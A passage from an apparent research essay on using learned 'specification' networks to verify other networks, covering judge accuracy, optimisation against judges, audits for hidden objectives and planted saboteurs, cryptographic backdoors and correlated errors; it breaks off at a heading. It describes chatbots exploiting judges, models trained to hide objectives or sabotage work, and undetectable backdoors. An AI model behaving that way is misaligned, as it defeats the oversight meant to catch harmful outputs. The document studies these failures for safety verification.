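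Sending work back is the most useful of these answers for designing g. The judge g can reject every reply that it cannot clearly classify as harmless, which also loses some good ones. But g has to recognise which replies it cannot classify, and someone who wants to fool it will look for replies that it is wrongly confident are harmless. Reviewers of papers and fraud investigators don't have to catch everything either. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of a wider disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to whether checking work is easier than doing it, since people can safely delegate far more work to AI if checking it is easy.

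Even if judging a result is easier than producing it, that does not make a neural judge accurate enough to serve as a specification. A judge that misses 10% of harmful replies may be better at medicine than the chatbot it judges and still be useless as a definition of harm.

### What the measurements show

Networks can learn to recognise solutions they cannot produce. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers trained models based on Pythia-1B, a small language model, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. One type of model accurately separated correct routes from incorrect ones but could not generate a single correct route, even for the graphs in its training set. However, this task is in NP, so a short calculation can settle whether a route is correct.

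A similar "generation-verification gap" appears in factual recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right about half the time. When they gave it a score to check, it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model accepts the right claim and rejects the wrong one in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), and does the reverse in 2.4%.

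The model scored higher at judging results than at producing them, but the gap is about half as wide as the raw figures suggest. Those figures are 84% for judging, the average of 80% and 88%, and 50% for producing. Random guessing would get half of all yes-or-no questions right but would almost never get a basketball score right. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect judgement is 100, the 84% becomes 68, which reduces the gap from 34 points to 18.

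Studies of mathematical proofs need similar care. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three leading models of the time attempted 80 recent Olympiad problems. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions as correct or wrong, and 29 models tried to reproduce their labels. GPT-5 judged individual steps best, and its accuracies on correct and wrong steps averaged 86.5%.

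Pandit and colleagues also had the three models judge their own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly, which the researchers took as a hopeful sign that judging is easier. But the comparison favours judging. A judge that calls every step correct agrees with the mathematicians on exactly the steps that were correct, so its judging score equals its solving score. To score higher at judging than at solving, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

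The share of wrong answers caught matters most for a specification network. The rates for *Hard2Verify* below follow from the two averages that Pandit and colleagues publish for each judge. The last row comes from a 2025 evaluation. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests judges on university-level proofs, cites that evaluation as evidence that judges are too agreeable.

| Judge | What it judged | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones caught | Source |
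|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Basketball scores | 80% | 88% | Davidson and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Steps in Olympiad solutions | 88% | 79% | Pandit and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Steps in Olympiad solutions | 97% | 44% | Pandit and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Steps in Olympiad solutions | 98% | 14% | Pandit and colleagues |
| Several language models | Proposed solutions | Over 96% | Under 25% | *QEDBENCH* |

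Weak judges approve nearly everything, and a single accuracy figure can hide this. For example, if nine out of ten solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 96% of the correct ones and rejects only 25% of the wrong ones would still score 89%.

Apart from GPT 5.4, these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) tested AI systems on 300 proof tasks from recent research in theoretical computer science. The best system solved 71%, and an automated judge agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof passed only if all three model judges approved it. On 1,000 proofs, this rule passed 45 that a human grader had failed and failed 76 that the grader had passed.

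Some of those 121 disagreements may be the human grader's mistakes. GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample without being told who had given which verdict, and agreed with the judges 45% of the time. In 32 of the 45 cases where the judges were more lenient, the human grader had given a middling grade that the judges' scale did not include.

Skill at producing results also doesn't reliably predict skill at judging them. According to *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), leading models overlook critical errors in advanced proofs, and the models that write the best proofs are not always the best at checking them. A team that wants to use a model as g therefore has to measure its judging ability separately.

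### Where the gap closes or reverses

Davidson and colleagues studied how the gap arises by teaching eight open models from four families invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictitious disease. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could state it, and the gap usually closed once they had seen the fact often enough. Among real facts, some models could not even recognise lottery numbers that few people write about. On this evidence, the gap is widest for facts that a model has only partly learned.

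An update can make a model worse at judging answers than at producing them. When the researchers replaced a fact in the training data with a new version, the models stopped producing the old answer but still accepted both. If a model judging a chatbot's medical advice behaved the same way after doctors lowered the recommended dose of a drug, it would still approve the old dose, while the chatbot, trained on the same update, would recommend the new one.

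Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, also changes the kind of mistakes a judge makes. Davidson and colleagues found that smaller models kept more of their ability to accept true statements than to reject false ones. If a team shrinks g so that a prover can handle it, g may therefore lose its ability to reject false statements, which is the ability the team needs most.

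Letting the judge reason for longer helps in some cases. On the Olympiad steps, Pandit and colleagues raised one open model's score from 61 to 75 this way, while taking a majority vote over many quick verdicts from a smaller model barely helped. But extra reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept factual statements, whether true or false. Longer reasoning also makes verification harder, because a prover would have to account for every word the judge might write before its verdict.

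Answers to open-ended questions are harder to judge than answers to puzzles with strict rules. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes models that improve by training on answers they have judged to be good. Training on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars improved one small model by about 10%. Training on open-ended questions brought gains of only 1.6% and 2.9% on two mathematics tests. These gains were probably smaller because the models could not tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning, though the difference between the two sets of questions may also have contributed.

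Stronger producers make judging harder too. All three judges in the *Hard2Verify* comparison caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, more easily than errors by the other two. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 could not find the stronger models' errors. Pandit and colleagues suspect that a judge needs some minimum ability to solve the problems, and *Variation in Verification* (2025) cites several other studies that link judging ability to solving ability. Developers who want to reuse the measurements of g must keep g fixed. If f improves while g stays the same, f's remaining mistakes may therefore become harder for g to catch.

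### From ordinary outputs to the worst ones

Suppose a judge is right 99% of the time on ordinary outputs, both harmful and harmless. If someone tries 300 harmful replies, each with an independent 1% chance of approval, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a training procedure that rewards a chatbot for the judge's approval also tries many replies and reinforces the ones that pass.

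The 99% may not even apply to the replies that such a search finds. For example, a judge might label every reply in Latin harmless. If one in 10,000 replies in its test set is in Latin, this fault lowers its measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. But a chatbot trained against that judge could learn to give dangerous advice in Latin, and it would pass the proof. A proof over all inputs also covers questions that nobody has asked, and the replies to those may be unlike any that the judge was tested on.

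*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes robustness under this kind of pressure part of the definition of a good verifier. The verifier must be accurate, use few resources, and not systematically reward false claims from a producer trained to fool it. The paper holds that such verifiers exist only where there is a formal standard, as in proof checking, program execution and the rules of games. Human raters, reward models and language-model judges all fail once the pressure is high enough.

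Its simulation shows the effect in a mild form. A producer makes N attempts of varying quality, a judge scores them, and the producer keeps the one with the highest score. If the judge's scores have correlation ρ with true quality, the average quality of the chosen attempt is

> ρ × E[the highest of N random draws]

in standard deviations above the mean. For N = 4,096, the expected highest draw is about 3.6. A perfect judge would therefore pick an attempt 3.6 standard deviations above average, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would pick one only 1.8 above.

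In this simulation, the chosen attempt keeps improving as N grows because the judge's errors follow a bell curve. Real judges can do worse. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which optimising against a learned reward model steadily raised the score that model gave, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

### When the judge is a proof checker

AI systems have recently proved several famous mathematical conjectures, after searches that would have found flaws in any learned judge. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson reports that Anthropic models produced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to get through it, but Lean's proof checker can check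 all of it.

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations built from addition and multiplication. Both proofs have Lean versions, which Aaronson considers a much higher standard than journals normally require. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard certain optimisation problems are to approximate, also came with a Lean certificate, though apparently nobody understood the argument yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof with colleagues for weeks before giving talks on it.

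More attempts by the models don't make a false proof more likely to pass, whereas they do make a harmful reply more likely to pass a learned judge. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the conjecture. Aaronson expects sceptics to seize on places where the Lean code differs slightly from the written paper. Such differences do no harm in the argument if the checker accepts it, but they would matter in the statement. Experts can compare the two statements without reading the proof.

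Some of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October had no Lean certificates. People and language models sometimes miss errors when they judge proofs written in ordinary prose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a reviewing system built on leading language models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of the eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

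OSVerify's success shows that a better learned judge can find errors that others miss, but its users cannot know which errors it misses. In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two ways of constructing a mathematical basis give the same result. OpenAI's Codex reviewed the draft, and OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro fixed that error, and ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times without finding a problem. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof.

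## Can the specification network be audited better than the system it judges?

A developer can concede that g may be wrong and still argue that it is easier to examine than f, because it answers one question and can stay the same across versions of f. An audit of g (an examination by people who did not build it) can therefore be more thorough than would be practical for each new version of f.

The audit has to show that g misses few signs in the images that cars will encounter, including kinds of image that the test set lacks. Random samples provide little evidence about those kinds. Suppose g misses every sign with a certain pattern of frost on it, and one sign in 1,000 has that pattern. A random set of 150 signs has an 86% chance of containing none of them, yet on a frosty morning in some towns, most signs might have the pattern. Auditing an output judge is harder still, because the inputs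 that matter include replies from chatbots that nobody has trained yet.

### Fresh labels from an outside body

Xie and colleagues include reference networks provided by regulators or inspection bodies such as TÜV in a short list of "conceivable ways" to obtain specification networks. They mention minimum standards for safety-critical systems as one use, but don't describe how such a body would test the networks it publishes.

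A sensible procedure would start with images g's developers have never had. The inspectors would have people label them, record the weather and distance for each, and keep the set secret so nobody can train on it. If g misses none of 3,000 signs, its miss rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. But if only 60 of those signs have snow on them, the limit for snowy signs is about 5%. The inspectors can lower that limit by collecting more pictures of snowy signs, but only if they think to test for snow.

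Publishing g lets outsiders test it in conditions that the inspectors forgot. A road authority in a cold region can run g on its own photographs, and one clear picture of a sign that g misses is useful to every carmaker. Outsiders can rarely test f this way because a carmaker has commercial reasons to keep it private.

The same openness helps attackers. Anyone with the weights can calculate which changes to a picture push g's score towards "no". If all carmakers verify their systems against one reference network, a picture changed enough to get a "no" falls outside all of their proofs. Some of the cars will still brake, but no proof guarantees it. Keeping the test images secret doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the weights. The regulator could keep g secret too, but would then have to run the prover for every carmaker, and outsiders could no longer look for misses.

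Repairs are also awkward, because when the regulator retrains g to fix a published miss, existing proofs apply only to the old network and every carmaker has to run its prover again. The regulator would probably fix misses in batches, so between releases certificates would rest on a network with publicly known faults.

### Counterexamples as evidence about g

A person who looks at a counterexample can often tell whether f or g is wrong. Xie and colleagues counted every counterexample as a failure of f, although the detector may have been wrong on some of the digit images.

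However, these counterexamples can reveal only g's false alarms, because g outputs yes on every counterexample and no on every miss. Likewise, a harmful reply that an output judge approves satisfies the requirement, so it never appears as a counterexample.

To find misses, a team has to reverse the query and have the prover search for an image on which f detects a stop sign and g outputs no. This works if f labels the signs it detects. If f only outputs driving commands, many of the results will show the car braking for a pedestrian or a red light instead of a stop sign.

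A repair loop could use both questions:

1. The prover searches for a disagreement in either direction.
2. Someone who doesn't know which network gave which output labels the image.
3. The team adds the labelled image to the training data of the network that was wrong, and retrains that network.
4. The prover runs again, and the loop continues until it proves that no disagreement is left.
5. People label a fresh set of images, and the team measures the final g on them.

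Without the second step, the team might retrain g to agree with f, and the loop would still end. The fifth step is necessary because the prover returns whichever image its search reaches first, so the share of counterexamples in which g is at fault is not an estimate of how often g errs on the road.

The table shows the best such a loop can achieve. Of 10,000 signs, each network at first misses 100, including 40 that both miss. Every repair works and introduces no new errors.

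| Stage | Missed by f | Missed by g | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repairs | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| After repairing f on signs that only g detected | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| After repairing g on signs that only f detected | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Neither question can reveal the last 40 signs, because the networks agree on them. The loop ends with full agreement and a successful proof, but both networks still miss 0.4% of signs. The proof would also succeed if the networks shared no misses, so only labels from people can distinguish the two cases.

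### Reading the mechanism

Auditors who have the weights can also try to work out how g reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that people can follow. An auditor might discover this way that g relies on the white letters and will miss a sign whose letters are under snow. The auditor wouldn't need to have seen a picture of such a sign, which a test set can easily leave out.

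Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on a very simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and to copy what they attended to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove how accurate the networks are over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

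| Method of proof | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check the network's main parts separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second method takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third loses much more because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. These hardly affect the output in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine, and the worst-case errors grow from one part of the network to the next.

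A stop-sign detector is harder to audit for a more basic reason. Gross and colleagues could prove accuracy because "the largest number" has a mathematical definition, which "stop sign" lacks. An auditor who fully understood g would know what it responds to, but would still have to judge whether that amounts to a stop sign. People can at least make that judgement from an explanation of g, but not from thousands of weights.

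For larger networks, the best evidence comes from blind audits, in which one team plants a fault in a model and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Those beliefs came from training on invented documents, which described 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate where it doesn't belong. The chatbot was then trained to hide its objective.

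Three of the four teams found the objective. All three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send questions to the model. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name. But Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search of the training data could have produced the same result. They also warn that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because some of the documents spell out the preferences. A regulator that audits g should still ask for its training data as well as its weights.

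Later results are less encouraging. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 language models and had an AI agent look for them. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which gives the model many different pieces of text to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. One of these, meant to steer the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

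Success also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from written descriptions. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger auditor may well do better. But the agent could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right, whereas a real auditor would have no answer key to show which of ten guesses to believe.

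Auditing behaviour alone can work when the fault is obvious enough. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor five models, three of which had learned to openly sabotage work at Anthropic. Helped by an auditing agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores alone exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid this evidence. A low average miss rate for g can similarly hide a few kinds of image on which g does disastrously, so auditors should also look at the worst cases one by one.

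In all these experiments, someone knew the right answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* identifies the problem that remains when nobody does, which is how to rule out faults the audit missed.

### Building g to be readable

Developers could instead build a g that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Either is readable if its terms are readable. An auditor can understand a question like "Does the sign have eight sides?", but the camera supplies only pixels, and a question like "Is pixel 112 brighter than 0.4?" means nothing to an auditor.

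One compromise is to build the specification from concepts that people have named. Three detectors could report whether the image contains a red surface, an octagon and the letters STOP, and a written rule would combine their answers. Auditors could read the rule and test each detector separately. But the detectors would be trained networks, so each would raise the original auditing problem on a narrower task. If the rule requires all three features and each detector misses its feature in 1% of signs, g could miss up to 3% of signs. A rule that requires any two would miss only about 0.03% if the detectors erred independently, but their errors can be correlated because snow can hide all three features at once.

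A newer method builds the network without training it. In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a plain-language specification and writes a program that sets every weight of a small network. The researchers then certified 12 of 15 such networks as exact on every input in a stated domain, one of them after correcting a single constant. One network checks card numbers for typing errors, and its certificate covers all 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit strings. Another determines whether a completed sudoku is valid.

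They also tried 30 new specifications and certified the first attempt as exact for 25. The other five were tax schedules, where the networks came within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million. The certificates account for rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and hold for any order of addition, so they avoid the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic that affects many provers.

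Certificates also revealed limits that tests had missed. A shortest-path network passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points, but its certificate shows that it gives wrong answers for distances above 4,096. When the researchers altered single weights, 20,000 random tests missed 42 of the 567 alterations that made a network inexact.

All the certified tasks have a written rule, and none involves recognising objects in camera images. A faulty rule, such as an outdated tax schedule, is as easy to certify as a correct one.

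If people can read all of g, it probably didn't have to be a network, because they could usually write its rule directly into the logical requirement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that for a stand-alone rule "the program itself is simpler". A network can still be convenient when a chip or a prover accepts nothing else, as with the power-grid formulas in the 2026 competition. Such a g avoids the objection to neural specifications, but it also lacks the usual reason for using one. A partly readable g is more useful for stop signs, because auditors can see which learned parts they need to test.

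### When the trainer plants the fault

The faults in g discussed so far have been accidental, but whoever trains g could also plant one on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that buys a loan-approval network. The supplier has built in a backdoor that changes the network's answer when someone with a secret key alters the input slightly. The supplier can then charge applicants to learn what small change to the amount they request will guarantee approval. A backdoor in g might make it output no for any stop sign with a certain faint pattern on it.

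A trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an auditor who can only run the network on chosen inputs. The trainer adds a component that checks part of the input for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of the key can produce. When the signature is valid, the component takes over the output. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. Forging one is infeasible if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. An auditor who reads the weights may notice the extra component, but still can't find an input that triggers it.

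Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights requires stronger assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues hide one in networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. In one version, an auditor who could efficiently detect the tampering could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers assume are hard. A second version, for ReLU networks, relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a planted cluster in a random graph. Both guarantees apply only to auditors with limited computing time.

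Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key to the lattice version can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as the backdoor's. Their own construction covers deep networks if the first layer is random and fixed, the later layers preserve distances to within a limited factor, and the inputs are whole numbers. The weights of honest and backdoored networks then follow almost the same distribution, so even unlimited computing time barely helps to tell them apart. The backdoor is a pattern that the trainer can add to any input with almost no effect on the output, and nobody else can efficiently find a change with as little effect.

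*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 method to modern image classifiers. In one of its tests, a backdoored network labelled altered pictures of ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean network. On ordinary pictures, the backdoored network was 91% accurate and the clean one 94%.

These results apply to f as much as to g, and they assume a network large enough for the underlying mathematical problem to be hard. A detector with 15 hidden neurons, like the one for traffic signs in the 2022 experiment, is small enough for a prover to search completely. For larger networks, these results give a regulator reason not to rely on an audit to find misses that an untrusted supplier has planted in g. It would be safer for the regulator to train g itself. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and demand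 proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure.

Auditing is more promising if an attacker can tamper only with training labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a training procedure that installs a secret trigger rule through labels can also be used to learn that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule by running the same procedure. But the defender first has to obtain examples of the trigger, and the result doesn't cover trainers who tamper with the random numbers or the weights.

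A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. With n = 100, a user who wants 7 + 5 can pick a random number such as 38 and ask for 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which is 67 modulo 100. The user then asks the program to add those two results, which gives 112, or 12 modulo 100. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly right.

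The method works because the answer to one addition follows from the answers to other, randomly chosen ones. The 2024 paper proves similar results for prediction tasks whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable rule for recognising stop signs, since the labels of other random pictures don't determine whether a given picture contains one. The defence is therefore proved only for properties with a simple mathematical form, and people rarely need a specification network for those.

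## Does training the specification network independently remove the problem?

Xie and colleagues advise developers to train g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture and training settings, such as the learning rate. They hope g will then make different mistakes. If f overlooks faded signs because its training images contained few of them, a g trained on other images may detect them, and the prover can return an image of one as a counterexample.

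Xie and colleagues only partly follow this advice in their own experiment. In most of their tests, f and g have the same hidden layers, and they don't report whether the two networks were trained on separate images.

The competition benchmark that checks an image generator against a discriminator departs much further from the advice. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) explains that, in a generative adversarial network, developers train the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones and the generator to fool the discriminator. The generator therefore learns from the network that later checks it. Ladner and colleagues don't explain how the benchmark's developers trained the discriminator to estimate distances. If they rewarded the generator whenever the discriminator recovered the requested distance, the two networks could learn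 the same error. For example, the generator might draw vans slightly too large and the discriminator might accept that size as correct.

### What independence is needed for

The bound from g's miss rate doesn't require the networks to be independent. It already counts every sign g misses as a failure of f, so it holds however similar the two networks are. If g is a copy of f, the proof is trivial and the bound is still correct, but it equals f's own miss rate, which the team could have measured without g.

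The labels used to measure g have to be independent of both networks. Labelling teams often save time by letting a network propose labels for people to correct. Suppose f proposes the labels for 10,000 images of stop signs. The network g misses 200 of the signs, and the labellers overlook 150 of those because f missed them too. The team then records 50 misses among 9,850 signs, or about 0.5%, when the true rate is 2%, so the bound is about a quarter of what it should be.

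Independence also matters to anyone who wants to claim a failure rate below the bound. If signs appear in 1% of frames and g misses 2% of them, the bound is 2 failures in 10,000 frames. A carmaker might argue that the real rate is far lower because a separate team trained f on other images, so f will brake for most of the signs that g misses. The proof can't support this argument because it doesn't cover f's behavior on images where g misses a sign.

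Independence matters even more for a team with an output judge, because it has no such bound. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and g misses 2% of harmful replies from other chatbots. At that rate, of every 10,000 replies from this chatbot, g would approve 2 harmful ones. But suppose half of this chatbot's harmful replies repeat an outdated dose from a handbook that g also learned from. Then g approves all of those, so it approves at least 50 harmful replies in every 10,000.

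### After a proof, the errors coincide

After a successful proof, g also misses every sign that f still fails to brake for, no matter how independently developers trained the two networks. A carmaker therefore gains nothing by installing g as a backup for f.

Suppose f and g each miss 200 of 10,000 signs, including 40 that both miss. The developers retrain f until it brakes for the 160 signs that only g detected, and the proof succeeds. Now f misses only the 40 signs that g also misses, or 0.4% of the total. An engineer who multiplied that rate by g's 2% would expect a car with both networks to miss 0.008% of signs, but it would miss 0.4%, fifty times as many. It would have missed the same 40 signs before the retraining.

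Software engineers have seen this effect in back-to-back testing, where they compare the outputs of two versions of a program, as testers do when they use Csmith to compare compilers. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) considers the worst case, in which versions that fail on the same input always give the same wrong output. The testing then improves each version but not a system that combines them, because it removes only failures that the other version would have covered. After exhaustive testing, the versions fail identically, so the pair is no more reliable than either version alone.

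A proof over all images has the same effect as an exhaustive back-to-back test, but only in one direction. The requirement allows g to output no when f brakes, so g can still miss signs that f handles correctly.

### Why networks trained apart still err together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how often separately written programs fail on the same input, and their reasoning also applies to networks. Some images are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a network misses the sign in image x, if the network is picked at random from all those a given kind of training might have produced. Later writers call θ the difficulty of x.

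For any one image, two networks trained separately fail independently, so both miss the sign with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all images with signs gives

> P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If the networks' errors were independent, the probability that both miss a sign would be (E[θ])². The actual probability is this plus the variance of θ. Because a variance is never negative, the networks miss signs together at least as often as independence would predict. The two probabilities are equal only if every image is equally hard.

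Suppose θ is 0.2 for a tenth of the images, perhaps those with snow on the sign, and 0 for the rest. Each network then misses 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of signs. Both networks miss the same sign 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.4% of the time, ten times the 0.04% that independent failures would give. When one network misses a sign, the image must be from that tenth, so the other network has a 20% chance of missing it instead of 2%.

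In this model, training g separately from f does not make their errors independent, even if the two networks share no images, code or developers. The errors are dependent as long as both networks do the same task and some instances of that task are harder than others.

The table shows what these figures imply for the stop-sign requirement after a successful proof, if both networks had a known miss rate of 2% before any repairs.

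| Assumption | Signs that both miss | Failures per million frames |
|---|---|---|
| None (worst case) | Up to 2% | Up to 200 |
| Shared difficulty, as in the example | 0.4% | 40 |
| Independent errors | 0.04% | 4 |

The last two rows also assume that the repairs don't change how f behaves on the signs g misses, but they could make it better or worse. Retraining f on snowy signs that g detects may help it with those g misses. But if the team uses g to label new training images, f also learns to keep driving whenever g outputs no, and failures can rise towards 200.

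Under this model, a carmaker would get a better backup than g by training a third detector separately from f and g and leaving it out of the proof. If the third detector also misses 20% of the hard signs, it will catch about 32 of the 40 signs in 10,000 that f still misses. Running g instead would take about as much computation and catch none of them.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence used human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides each output. The method's advocates assumed that the versions would rarely fail on the same input. Some also proposed relying on back-to-back tests, which treat an output as correct whenever two versions agree. Testing f against g without human labels relies on much the same assumption.

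In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

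Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that recalculates the result. The actual number was about ten times higher, which is coincidentally the same ratio as in the example with snowy signs.

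Some of the shared faults were mathematical mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways, with an angle of 0 or 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Programmers at the two universities were taught separately, but their programs still had faults in common.

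Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that the experiment had measured a casual programming process and "classroom programmers". They argued that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. The study the critics cited as contrary evidence had counted identical faults, but its published papers contained no test of whether failures were statistically independent. A later NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics favoured, again found that failures were not independent.

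The reply refutes the claim that careless work explains the result. The result still may not extend to other programs, because Knight and Leveson tested one small program, a limit they had stated from the start.

Their figures also show that separate development reduces failures. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for groups of three, about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been roughly 0.000001.

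### Forcing the errors apart

Knight and Leveson's students all worked in the same programming language. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one team may be easy for another. If θ_A is the difficulty of an image for the method behind f, and θ_B its difficulty for the method behind g, then

> P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

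The covariance is positive when the same images tend to be hard for both methods, but it can also be negative. Suppose f has trouble only with snow and g only with glare, each on a different tenth of the images. Each network still misses 2% of signs, but they never miss the same one, so they have fewer joint misses than they would if they failed independently. If half of the hard images are the same for both, they both miss 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.2% of signs.

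In these terms, Xie and colleagues advise developers to reduce the covariance. Training g on different images could plausibly do that, by exposing it to conditions that are rare in f's training data. Changing the learning rate is unlikely to help as much.

Using a different sensor for g would probably help more than either. A map of known sign positions, for example, works just as well in snow. But the prover needs a formula that links the input of f to the input of g. When both networks take the same camera image, the formula only has to set the two inputs equal. No comparable formula links a camera image to a map, so in this kind of neural specification g must take the same pixels as f, and neither network can detect a sign that is hidden from the camera.

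Splitting the training data also leaves each network with less to learn from. Popov and Littlewood show that when developers debug two versions of a program with the same tests, the versions fail together more often, on average, than if each had received its own set of the same size. But when tests are hard to produce and easy to run, it can be better to run both sets on both versions. This makes the versions more alike, but they fail together less often because more faults are removed. Labelled images are also hard to produce and easy to reuse, so splitting a small collection between f and g may leave more shared misses than training both networks on all of it. The result is only suggestive here because it assumes that every repair works and introduces no new errors, which retraining does not guarantee.

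Shared instructions can also undo the separation. Popov and Littlewood point out that a clarification sent to every team acts like a shared test, and that a mistaken one puts the same error in every version. If two groups of labellers follow a manual that tells them to skip signs partly hidden by branches, f and g will learn the same omission from different photographs.

### Shared errors among language models

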